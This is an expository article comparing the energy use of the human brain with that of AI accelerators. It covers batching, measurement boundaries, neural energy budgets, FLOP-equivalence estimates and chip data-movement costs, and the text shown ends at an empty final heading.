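# The energy efficiency gap between brains and AI hardware, and its strategic consequences

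## What is being compared, and in which units

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The data centres that train and run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models draw up to about a gigawatt each, some fifty million times as much. The energy efficiency gap between brains and AI hardware is the difference in the energy they need for comparable work. The brain has a huge advantage in some kinds of work but not in others, though writers on the subject usually describe the gap as huge and in the brain's favour. The result also depends heavily on which parts of a person or a computing site the comparison includes.

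The AI in this comparison is mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text using billions of stored numbers called weights. LLMs run on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which draws up to 700 watts.

### Units

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. A watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used at one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. A brain running at 20 watts therefore uses 480 Wh a day, or about 400 kilocalories. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the same 400-kilocalorie figure and puts the brain's share of the body's energy intake at 20–25%. A machine that draws more power can still use less energy if it finishes sooner. A 700-watt chip that finishes a job in one second uses 700 joules, while a 20-watt brain that takes a minute to do the same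 job uses 1,200.

Computer engineers count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chipmakers often quote efficiency in operations per second per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel and the figure is operations per joule. LLMs read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and tokens per second per watt likewise equal tokens per joule.

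An LLM uses energy in training, which sets its weights from data, and in inference, which runs the trained model to produce output. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that recent training runs of leading models used around 10²⁶ FLOP and that answering one chatbot message takes around 10¹⁴. One training run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion answers, a difference of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Many estimates in this subject are accurate only to within a factor of two or three, which matters little if brain and machine differ by a factor of a thousand but a great deal if they are close.

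### Why 20 watts against 700 watts says little

The popular comparison of power use in brains and computers is at least twenty years old. Zimmer (2006), in *You’re a Dim Bulb*, reported a claim by the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that the brain performs 10¹⁶ "calculations" a second on 10 watts, and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. Boahen compared the power needed for equal work, a condition that recent versions tend to drop. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the "vast computing infrastructure" of AI, and Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, makes much the same contrast. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) compares the 20 watts of a working brain with the megawatts that a large model draws during training. This sets a brain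 in use against a model that is still being trained and may later answer millions of people.

The chief fault in all of these is that they leave out throughput, the amount of work each side does in a given time. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory, makes this objection to setting an H100 beside a brain. A person holds one conversation at a time. An accelerator holds hundreds, and it has to do so to be efficient. To produce each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and the fetching costs energy whether one user is waiting or five hundred. Operators therefore process many requests together, a practice known as batching, so that one fetch serves them all. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token for a batch of *b* requests as

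E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

where *k* is the fixed cost of loading the weights and *m* is the cost that each further request adds. As the batch grows, the fixed part shrinks towards nothing and the energy per token settles near *m*.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the effect on Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100. Running Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, the chip used 0.209 joules per token at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 joules at 512. Fitting the formula to those two points gives a *k* of about 10 joules and an *m* of about 0.13. A lone user would then use about 10 joules per token, over sixty times as much as one user among 512. Two points make a weak fit, and the lone-user figure extrapolates well outside them, but it gives an idea of how much batching matters.

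In the same measurements, each of the 512 conversations accounts for about 2 watts if the B200 draws its full rated kilowatt. At 0.151 joules per token, the chip produces some 6,600 tokens a second, or 13 for each user, which is faster than people talk. Qwen 3 32B is much smaller than the leading models, so the 2-watt figure doesn't apply to them. But a chip's power draw is almost useless for judging its efficiency unless it is divided by the work done, and the same is true of a data centre's gigawatt.

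### Four measures

A useful comparison needs a unit of work to divide the energy by. There are four obvious candidates, and they give very different answers.

Energy per operation is the most physical of these measures. In the brain, an operation is one signal crossing one synapse, the junction between two neurons, and in a machine it is one arithmetic operation. Olin-Ammentorp takes an average of 0.7 signals a second at each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. This measure can show how close silicon has come to biological tissue as a device, but not how many operations a task needs or whether a synaptic signal and a multiplication do the same amount of computing. Olin-Ammentorp calls equating the two "undoubtedly reductive" but does so anyway because modern AI rests on that equivalence.

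Energy per word compares brains and LLMs by their output. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. For an LLM, Olin-Ammentorp doubles the measured energy per token, assuming two tokens per word on average. That is high for ordinary English, so if anything it overstates the LLM's energy use. Words are easy to count, but this measure doesn't account for their quality or how many a task requires.

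Both sides of that division present difficulties. A talking person is also seeing, balancing and keeping a body alive, so one might want to attribute only part of the 20 watts to talking. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, point out that the brain's energy use stays remarkably stable across activities, which makes any such split hard to justify. Olin-Ammentorp attributes the whole budget to the words, arguing that the other processes are not optional. With LLMs, the number of tokens varies widely. Chung and colleagues found that models working through graduate-level science problems step by step used on average 25 times the energy per response of models in ordinary chat, partly because they wrote ten times as many tokens and partly because each token took more energy. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight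 LLMs* (2026), token counts differed by a factor of 6 to 14 between high and low configurations, while the energy per token varied independently by a factor of 3 to 10. Ranking models by tokens can therefore favor quite different models than ranking them by joules.

Energy per finished task avoids some of these problems. For a person, it is the time the job takes multiplied by an assumed power draw. For an AI system, it is the energy used by every model call, including failed attempts. This measure comes closest to what an employer would want to know, but it works only for tasks that both can finish to the same standard. It also doesn't show how much energy either would use on a different kind of task.

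Energy per course of learning counts the energy used before any of this work begins, whether in training a model or over the years in which a child becomes a competent adult. It can show how much energy it takes to produce one capable system from scratch, but not how much each later use takes, because a trained model, unlike a trained person, can be copied without limit. Toyoizumi and colleagues see the brain's advantage here, writing that it needs orders of magnitude less energy to learn and adapt over a lifetime.

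### Accounting boundaries

All four measures also require a decision about which energy to count. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, call this the measurement boundary, and their estimates for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant vary with it. They arrived at 0.10 Wh when they counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and 0.14 Wh when they counted the accelerators across the whole fleet. Adding the processors and memory that feed the accelerators (0.06 Wh), machines kept idle in reserve (0.02 Wh), and overhead such as cooling and power conversion (0.02 Wh) brought the total to 0.24 Wh. Both 0.10 and 0.24 Wh are correct within their boundaries, but even the larger figure excludes training, the external network and the user's own device.

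For humans, the narrowest boundary is the brain, and the next is the body that keeps it alive. The usual round figure for the body is 100 watts. Pontzer, Yamada and colleagues, in *Daily energy expenditure through the human life course*, analysed measurements on 6,421 people, and their formula gives about 115 watts for an adult with 45 kilograms of fat-free mass and about 140 watts for one with 60. Resting metabolism usually makes up 50–70% of the total, so 100 watts falls between these adults' resting rate and their average over the day.

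A wider boundary includes all the energy a person's way of life uses. Ostrovsky puts the average American household's electricity use at around 29,000 Wh a day, or 1,200 watts continuously. Adding fuel for cars and heating, and the energy that goes into goods and services, brings the total in rich countries to several thousand watts per person.

| Boundary for AI | Power per H100 | Boundary for a person | Power per person |
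|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 700 W | Brain | 20 W |
| Server (adds processors and memory) | about 1,000 W | Whole body | about 100 W |
| Data centre (adds idle machines, cooling and other overhead) | about 1,200 W | Total energy use in a rich country | several thousand W |

The server and data-centre rows apply Google's proportions to an H100 at full power. They are only illustrative, because Google serves Gemini mostly on chips it designs itself and its data centres are unusually efficient, with only 9% overhead. Chung and colleagues estimate that accelerators use 50–70% of a data centre's power. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share at less than half, which would raise the bottom figure to 1,400 watts or more.

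The machine column roughly doubles from top to bottom, while the human column grows more than a hundredfold. The choice of human boundary therefore affects the result far more than the choice of machine boundary, although published arguments about AI's energy use concentrate on the machine boundary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* gave the example of a hypothetical AI that needs a kilowatt for each running copy. It would use a hundred times as much power as a brain, taken there as 10 watts, but only ten times as much as the whole body.

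In New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, extended the comparison to include the energy used in human development. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, counting twenty years of food and then the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Altman argued that the fair test is how much energy a trained model and a person each need to answer a question, and that AI has "probably" already caught up by that measure. *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) records criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates.

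Altman is right to compare a model's training with a person's upbringing, and a model's answer with a person's answer. Adding human evolution to the person's side is harder to defend, because past humans also wrote the text that LLMs learn from, so their energy would belong on both sides. Altman had earlier put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, though Elsworth and colleagues criticize him for not stating what that figure includes. Taken at face value, it is about 1,200 joules, enough to run a brain for one minute, a whole body for twelve seconds, or a person's share of a rich economy for a fraction of a second. Whether AI matches a person's energy efficiency on a given question therefore depends on how long the person needs to answer it, and on whether one counts the energy used by the brain, the body, or the person's share of the economy.

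### Why the gap matters strategically

Energy per task determines how much AI a given electricity supply can run. Chung and colleagues note that many data centres already have less power than their operators would like, and Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. A gigawatt supports a million running copies of a system if each needs a kilowatt, and fifty million if each needs 20 watts. Energy per task also affects who can run these systems, because few organisations can obtain a gigawatt, while almost anyone can supply 20 watts. It also affects how easily outsiders can detect them. Epoch AI can identify the cooling equipment at Meta's Prometheus site in satellite images, but a machine as efficient as a brain would have no such equipment.

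## How the brain spends about 20 watts

The 20-watt figure comes from measurements of the brain's fuel use. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, takes a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for young adults. Burning that much glucose releases about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. Oxygen use gives a slightly lower figure of about 17 watts, based on the 49 millilitres a minute that Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, give for an average adult brain.

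The brain uses only about 5% more energy during active tasks than at rest, according to a review of brain-imaging studies by neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). *The restless brain* gives a similar figure, "often less than 5%". Five percent of 20 watts is one watt, so an hour of concentrated work adds about 1 Wh to the 20 Wh the brain would have used anyway.

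### Ion pumps, spikes and synapses

Neurons signal by letting ions (charged atoms) cross their outer membranes. Pumps in the membrane push sodium out and potassium in, which holds the inside of the cell at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside. When a neuron fires, channels open, sodium rushes in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels along the neuron's output fibre (the axon) to its synapses. There it lets in calcium, which triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron, and more sodium flows in.

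The ions run downhill through all of this, so the signals themselves need almost no energy at the time. The cost comes afterwards, when the pumps have to move the ions back. Cells pay for pumping with ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside them, and one ATP molecule removes three sodium ions. The number of ATP molecules needed to recover from a spike is therefore

N = *f* × *C* × Δ*V* / 3*e*

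where *C* is the electrical capacitance of the membrane, Δ*V* the size of the voltage jump and *e* the charge of one ion. The factor *f* allows for waste. If potassium leaves while sodium is still entering, the two currents partly cancel, and the cell has to let in more sodium to reach the same voltage.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up such costs for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They set *f* at 4, a value taken from the squid giant axon. Later recordings showed that mammalian neurons waste much less. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, repeated the calculation for the cerebral cortex with *f* at 1.24, and spikes were no longer the largest item.

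| Share of signalling energy | 2001 budget | 2012 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining resting voltages | 13% | 20% |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 9% |

*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* traces the early result to a different assumption, too low a probability that a spike releases transmitter, but also attributes the largest share of energy use to synapses. The estimate of that share may still be too low. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, suggest that the budgets underestimate the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold the transmitter. Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, dispute the usual assumption that inhibitory synapses use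 almost no energy.

These percentages leave out housekeeping, the energy that cells use to maintain themselves. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates from 25% of all energy use in rodent grey matter to 50% in the whole brain. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (2016), Engl, Jolivet and colleagues blocked one maintenance process at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured the change in oxygen consumption. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of consumption and making lipids for 18%, while protein synthesis accounted for little. If the 25–50% range holds for humans, housekeeping uses 5 to 10 of the brain's 20 watts. A chip has no equivalent energy use, because it doesn't rebuild itself while it works.

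### How few neurons can be active at once

Lennie scaled the 2001 energy budget up to the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. A human cortical neuron has longer fibres than a rat's and about 17,500 synapses, so one spike, with everything it sets off, uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rat figure. The neocortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, or nearly 9 watts. About half of that is unrelated to signalling, and another 38% maintains the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells. The remaining 13%, a little over one watt, restores the ions that spikes move.

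That watt, shared among 19 billion cortical neurons, supports an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. The main result is that only about one cortical neuron in 312 (50 divided by 0.16) can signal strongly at any moment, even if all the others are silent. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 a second, it would use more than the whole body.

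The exact ratio is uncertain, but these estimates all imply that most neurons are inactive at any moment. Under assumptions that all lower the energy per spike, Lennie's average rises to 0.94 spikes a second, or about one neuron in 53. Lennie also wrote before the correction to *f*. Changing *f* from 4 to 1.24 cuts the energy per spike by about a quarter and raises the average to roughly 0.22 spikes a second, or one neuron in 230.

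With so little power available, the brain has to direct energy to where it is needed. Glucose use in the visual cortex is about 50% higher during a rich flickering scene than in darkness, and from this Lennie estimates that between one neuron in 63 and one in 25 is active there during such a scene. Larios and colleagues describe how total blood flow to the brain stays constant while vessels near active neurons widen within about a second. Lennie suggests that this energy limit is part of the reason we cannot process everything at once and must attend selectively.

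Human neurons don't use an unusual amount of energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. The human brain uses about a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron. If a spike takes more energy in a human neuron than in a rat's, and both use about the same amount overall, the human neuron has to fire less often.

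### What makes the brain frugal

Low firing rates and sparse activity save energy because a silent neuron sends nothing through its thousands of synapses and uses little energy beyond its upkeep and maintaining its resting voltage. Lennie cites an analysis by Levy and Baxter in which the most energy-efficient fraction of active neurons shrinks as spikes use more energy relative to silence. With values for the human brain, the optimum is about 3%. Standard AI hardware instead multiplies whole tables of numbers, whether or not each entry matters. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, argue that the energy use of such hardware grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons, while a brain's grows in proportion to the number of real ones.

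The brain also saves energy by using lower voltages. A spike changes the membrane voltage by about a tenth of a volt, whereas chips run at roughly 0.7 to 1 volt. The energy needed to charge a given capacitance rises with the square of the voltage, so the brain uses 50 to 100 times less energy per unit of capacitance. But a neuron, with its ten centimetres of fine axon branches, has far more capacitance to charge than a transistor, which offsets much of the saving.

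The brain also saves energy by running slowly. A spike lasts about a millisecond, while a modern accelerator completes more than a million clock cycles in that time. Signals travel faster along thicker axons, but thicker axons have more membrane, and the energy a spike uses rises with membrane area. The average axon in the human cortex is only 0.3 micrometres across. The brain can work with slow parts because so many of them run in parallel.

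The brain also stores its memories in the same synapses that compute with them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates their total capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, assuming 4.7 bits for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The largest of 170 accelerators in the same comparison holds 288 gigabytes, at least 200 times less. In a chip, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. The brain doesn't have to fetch synaptic strengths from a separate memory, so it can be efficient without batching inputs.

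Sending signals takes a lot of energy in brains too, though how much depends on what counts as communication. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) separate computation from the work of sending spikes and releasing transmitter. They estimate that cortical computation uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts. Counting only the 0.1 watts would make the brain look 200 times more efficient than the 20-watt figure does. But the split is hard to reconcile with the 2012 budget, in which currents in the receiving neurons take half of all signalling energy, and spikes, release and recycling together take 30%. By those shares, computation uses more energy than communication if the receiving side counts as computation. A brain can't compute without communicating, so the full 20 watts is the safer figure to compare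 with a chip's total power.

### Synaptic operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp's range of 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule is based on 86 billion neurons with about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses each. At 0.7 spikes a second each, the neurons produce about 60 billion spikes a second, and each spike reaches all of its neuron's output synapses. The brain's 20 watts therefore support 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Both ends of the range use the same number of neurons, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of synapses per neuron.

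The firing rate is just as uncertain. Applying Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second to the same synapse counts would give 0.8 to 8 trillion signals per joule. Lennie's figures for the neocortex alone imply about 6 trillion, since its 330 trillion synapses each receive 0.16 signals a second and it uses nearly 9 watts. Lennie also assumes that half of all spikes arriving at a synapse release no transmitter. Counting only the spikes that do release it would halve every figure.

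All these figures divide the brain's total energy use by the number of signals it sends. One additional signal takes much less energy than this average. Making the 2.4 billion ATP molecules needed for a spike takes about 0.37 billionths of a joule of energy from glucose. Divided among 17,500 synapses, that is about 20 femtojoules (million-billionths of a joule) per signal, or nearly 50 trillion signals per joule. A brain that fired more often would therefore look more efficient on average, even if the extra spikes did nothing useful.

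### How much arithmetic would match a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) considers four methods of estimating how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what a brain does. Carlsmith wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce its performance. Processes inside a cell matter only if they change the signals the cell sends. Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling how each of 10¹¹ neurons responds to its inputs, at 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. Carlsmith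 expects, with less confidence, that learning also fits within this range. Other kinds of signalling are expected to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

The functional method estimates the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, shows how widely the results vary. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. That implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need far more computation, implying 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. An image classifier running at ten images a second, about as fast as people can recognise them, needs only 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but the visual cortex does much more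 than classify images.

The limit method sets an upper bound using the Landauer limit, the least energy that must become heat when a computer erases one bit. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each FLOP's worth of brain activity erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the conclusion persuasive but doesn't consider the method conclusive. He only briefly discusses the communication method, which would infer computing capacity from the brain's internal bandwidth.

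Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. The 10¹⁵ figure is the middle of the mechanistic range, and Carlsmith thinks the reasons for going lower are stronger than the reasons for going higher. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so a model may not need to represent every one. The brain also evolved under limits on size, energy and growth, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. But some neural-network models of a single neuron are so elaborate that a whole brain of them might need 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also warns that the choice of experts may have favoured low estimates.

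At 20 watts, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 50 trillion FLOP per joule, and the full mechanistic range is 0.5 trillion to 5,000 trillion. The central figure is close to the top of Olin-Ammentorp's range for synaptic operations. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both calculations start from the same synapse counts and similar firing rates.

One H100 performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so on Carlsmith's central estimate a single chip can do enough arithmetic to match a brain. But its 80 gigabytes of memory are too little, less than a seven-hundredth of Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate for the brain. Carlsmith also stresses that one can't tell from FLOP/s alone which computers would suffice.

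### Whether synaptic signals and FLOP are comparable

One objection to this conversion is that FLOPs and synaptic signals are different kinds of quantity. A FLOP is exactly defined, whereas a synaptic signal may fail to arrive, its effect depends on when and where it lands, and it can change the synapse it passes through. Chiel and colleagues point out that synapses and the branches of a single neuron also process information themselves. They think the brain's efficiency in FLOP terms may remain unknown until researchers define a biological unit, which they call the BioFlop. Rating the brain by the arithmetic a person can do also looks absurd, since someone multiplying long numbers on paper might manage one operation a minute, or less than a thousandth of a FLOP per joule.

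Carlsmith accepts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has no clear meaning, but argues that a FLOP/s budget large enough to reproduce what neurons do is large enough for the brain's tasks, whether or not neurons do anything like arithmetic. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge, but one can work out how many bricks would do the job that its steel does. That number is enough for a bridge, though a better design might need fewer.

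This reply is good enough for an energy comparison if the result is treated as an upper bound. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to simulate the relevant signalling, the brain's work is equivalent to at most 50 trillion FLOP per joule. Software that gets the same results with fewer operations could lower that figure. The bound covers only arithmetic, and a simulation would also use energy to move data.

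The bound depends on a judgement about which biological details matter. Models that include far more of them need far more energy. *Information Thermodynamics* puts the power use of the supercomputer of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, at about 400,000 watts. Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate, based on that project's energy use, that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more than the annual energy output of the United States. Carlsmith's range assumes that most of this detail is unnecessary, which nobody had shown even for very small nervous systems when his report appeared. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

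## How AI chips spend energy on each operation

When an AI chip generates text for a single user, it uses nearly all of its energy to fetch numbers from memory and very little for arithmetic. Arithmetic takes a larger share when the chip serves hundreds of users at once. The number of operations a chip performs per joule therefore depends heavily on its workload, which complicates any comparison with the 50 trillion FLOP per joule that Carlsmith's central estimate implies for the brain.

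### One token's path through an accelerator

An LLM's weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, but its processor has only 50 megabytes of shared cache and 34 megabytes of registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, according to Olin-Ammentorp. A model with 32 billion 16-bit weights takes up 64 gigabytes, over a thousand times what the cache can hold, so the processor has to read the weights from HBM again for every token.

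The model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers. In each layer, the chip multiplies this list by tables of weights. It copies a block of weights from HBM to the chip's cache, then to a small memory beside one group of arithmetic units, then into the units. The units multiply each weight by a number from the list and add the product to a running total. The totals become the list for the next layer. The chip also reads the key-value (KV) cache, which stores results for earlier tokens in the conversation. After the last layer, the chip uses the list to compute a score for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, and the chip starts again at the first layer. The chip therefore uses each weight once per new token, for one multiplication and one addition.

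*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy used by Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), at 11.68 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, pJ) per bit read from HBM and 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation. Fetching one 16-bit weight therefore takes 187 pJ, while using it once takes about 1 pJ. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the steps in between on the A100, the GPU that preceded the H100.

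| Step on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| Read a 16-bit number from HBM | 210 pJ |
| Receive it from another GPU | 128 pJ |
| Read it from the shared cache | 75 pJ |
| Read it from the memory beside the arithmetic units | 25 pJ |
| One operation in the general-purpose (vector) units | 13 pJ |
| One operation in the matrix units | 0.7 pJ |

Both papers take their HBM and arithmetic figures from the same set of benchmarks, so their agreement is not independent evidence. But Karfakis and colleagues also used the figures to predict the energy of whole training and inference runs on A100s, without fitting anything to those runs, with average errors between 3% and 7%.

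### Why moving data takes so much energy

Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, starts from the formula for charging a wire or transistor:

E = ½*CV*²

Here *V* is the voltage and *C* the capacitance, which for a wire grows with its length. Moving one bit a millimetre across a chip takes about 100 femtojoules, while adding takes about 1 femtojoule per bit. Moving a bit a hundredth of a millimetre uses about as much energy as adding it, and a 48-millimetre round trip across a GPU uses about 4,800 times as much. Reading from memory outside the chip takes even more energy. Dally gives 640 picojoules to read a word from ordinary memory of this kind, 50 picojoules from memory on the chip, and 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits.

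Published ratios of data-movement energy to arithmetic energy vary widely because they compare different things. The factor of 64,000 mentioned earlier compares access to ordinary memory with an addition alone. On the H100 the ratio is only about 180, partly because HBM uses less energy per bit, and partly because a real operation also includes multiplying and fetching and decoding instructions. On a conventional processor, instruction overhead uses nearly all the energy. Dally gives 250 pJ for one instruction and 0.03 pJ for the 16-bit addition inside it. A GPU's matrix units do a whole block of arithmetic per instruction, which cuts the overhead to around a fifth. Its vector units do less arithmetic per instruction, and on the A100 they use 18 times as much energy per operation as the matrix units.

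Data movement doesn't always dominate, though. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that moving data took only 17.9% of the energy when Nvidia's B200 multiplied two 8,192-by-8,192 tables of numbers. Reads from HBM accounted for just 3.8% of the total. Each number takes part in 8,192 products, so the chip can use it many times after fetching it from HBM once. Training a model or reading a long prompt is similar, because the chip can process thousands of tokens together. Writing an answer is different because each token depends on the one before.

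### Batching in numbers

The H100 figures give estimates of *k* and *m* in Olin-Ammentorp's batching formula, E(b) = (*mb* + *k*)/*b*. Fetching all the weights of a 32-billion-weight model takes 32 billion × 187 pJ, so *k* is about 6 joules. Computing one token takes 64 billion operations at 0.52 pJ each, so *m* is about 0.033 joules.

| Users in the batch | Fetching, per token | Arithmetic, per token | Total |
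|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 J | 0.033 J | 6.0 J |
| 8 | 0.75 J | 0.033 J | 0.78 J |
| 64 | 0.093 J | 0.033 J | 0.13 J |
| 180 | 0.033 J | 0.033 J | 0.067 J |
| 512 | 0.012 J | 0.033 J | 0.045 J |

At about 180 users, fetching and arithmetic take equal amounts of energy. Beyond that point larger batches save little.

The fit to measurements on a B200 gave a *k* of about 10 joules and an *m* of about 0.13, for a model of this size. The estimate from components gets the scale of *k* right but makes *m* about four times too small. Each user has a separate KV cache, which the chip must read for that user alone, and moving data around inside the chip uses energy too. The chip also draws power while its arithmetic units wait. (Vartziotis and colleagues count six operations per weight instead of two, which is the usual count for training. It would triple the arithmetic column, and for inference it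 is probably too high.)

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that reading the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters from low-power memory takes 2.24 joules per token, and treats this as a minimum that more efficient arithmetic can't reduce. That is correct for a device with one user. In a batch of 100 users, one read serves everyone, so each user's share is about 0.02 joules. A data centre can therefore run a given model on far less energy per token than a phone or home computer can, even if their chips are equally good.

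Small batches waste arithmetic as well. Matrix units work on blocks of a fixed width, and the chip fills unused places with zeros. When Karfakis and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights for 1 to 32 users, the A100 did up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. The padding took up to a fifth of the energy used by the chip's activity.

Operators can't batch without limit, partly because each user waits longer for the next token and partly because memory runs out. Chung and colleagues found that a single H100 running GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had room for only 64 requests at once. Two H100s had room for 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%, even though two chips draw more power than one. Karfakis and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation, where replacing HBM with a cheaper type of memory raised the energy per bit by 1.4 times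 but tripled the capacity. For users willing to accept fewer than 20 tokens a second, the extra capacity allowed larger batches and produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule.

### Why a brain needs no batching

A synapse stores its strength where the signal arrives, so the brain has no equivalent of *k*. On Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate, the brain handles 7 × 10¹³ synaptic signals a second, and each synapse stores about 4.7 bits. If the brain kept those bits in HBM, fetching them for every signal at the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit would take about 3,800 watts, nearly 200 times the power the whole brain uses.

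The brain does have fixed costs of another kind, in housekeeping and in maintaining resting voltages, but it can't share them among independent requests.

Chip designers can imitate the brain's local storage by keeping the weights in memory on the processor. But this memory takes up a lot of space because each bit needs six transistors, and the memory cells have barely shrunk in recent generations of chips. A large model therefore has to be spread over many processors. The later discussion of physical limits covers designs that borrow more directly from the brain.

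Olin-Ammentorp puts the brain's memory capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes. Even with HBM, matching that would take roughly 200 to 2,000 of Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, which has 288 gigabytes according to the company. Nobody knows how much of that capacity the brain needs for any particular task, and LLMs can do many tasks with far less.

The closest equivalent in current LLMs to the brain's sparse activity is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Qwen 3 30B A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, so it needs around a tenth of the arithmetic of the ordinary 32-billion-weight version. But Chung and colleagues found that it used only 3.56 times less energy. In a large batch, different tokens need different weights, so the chip still fetches most of them.

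### Peak operations per joule

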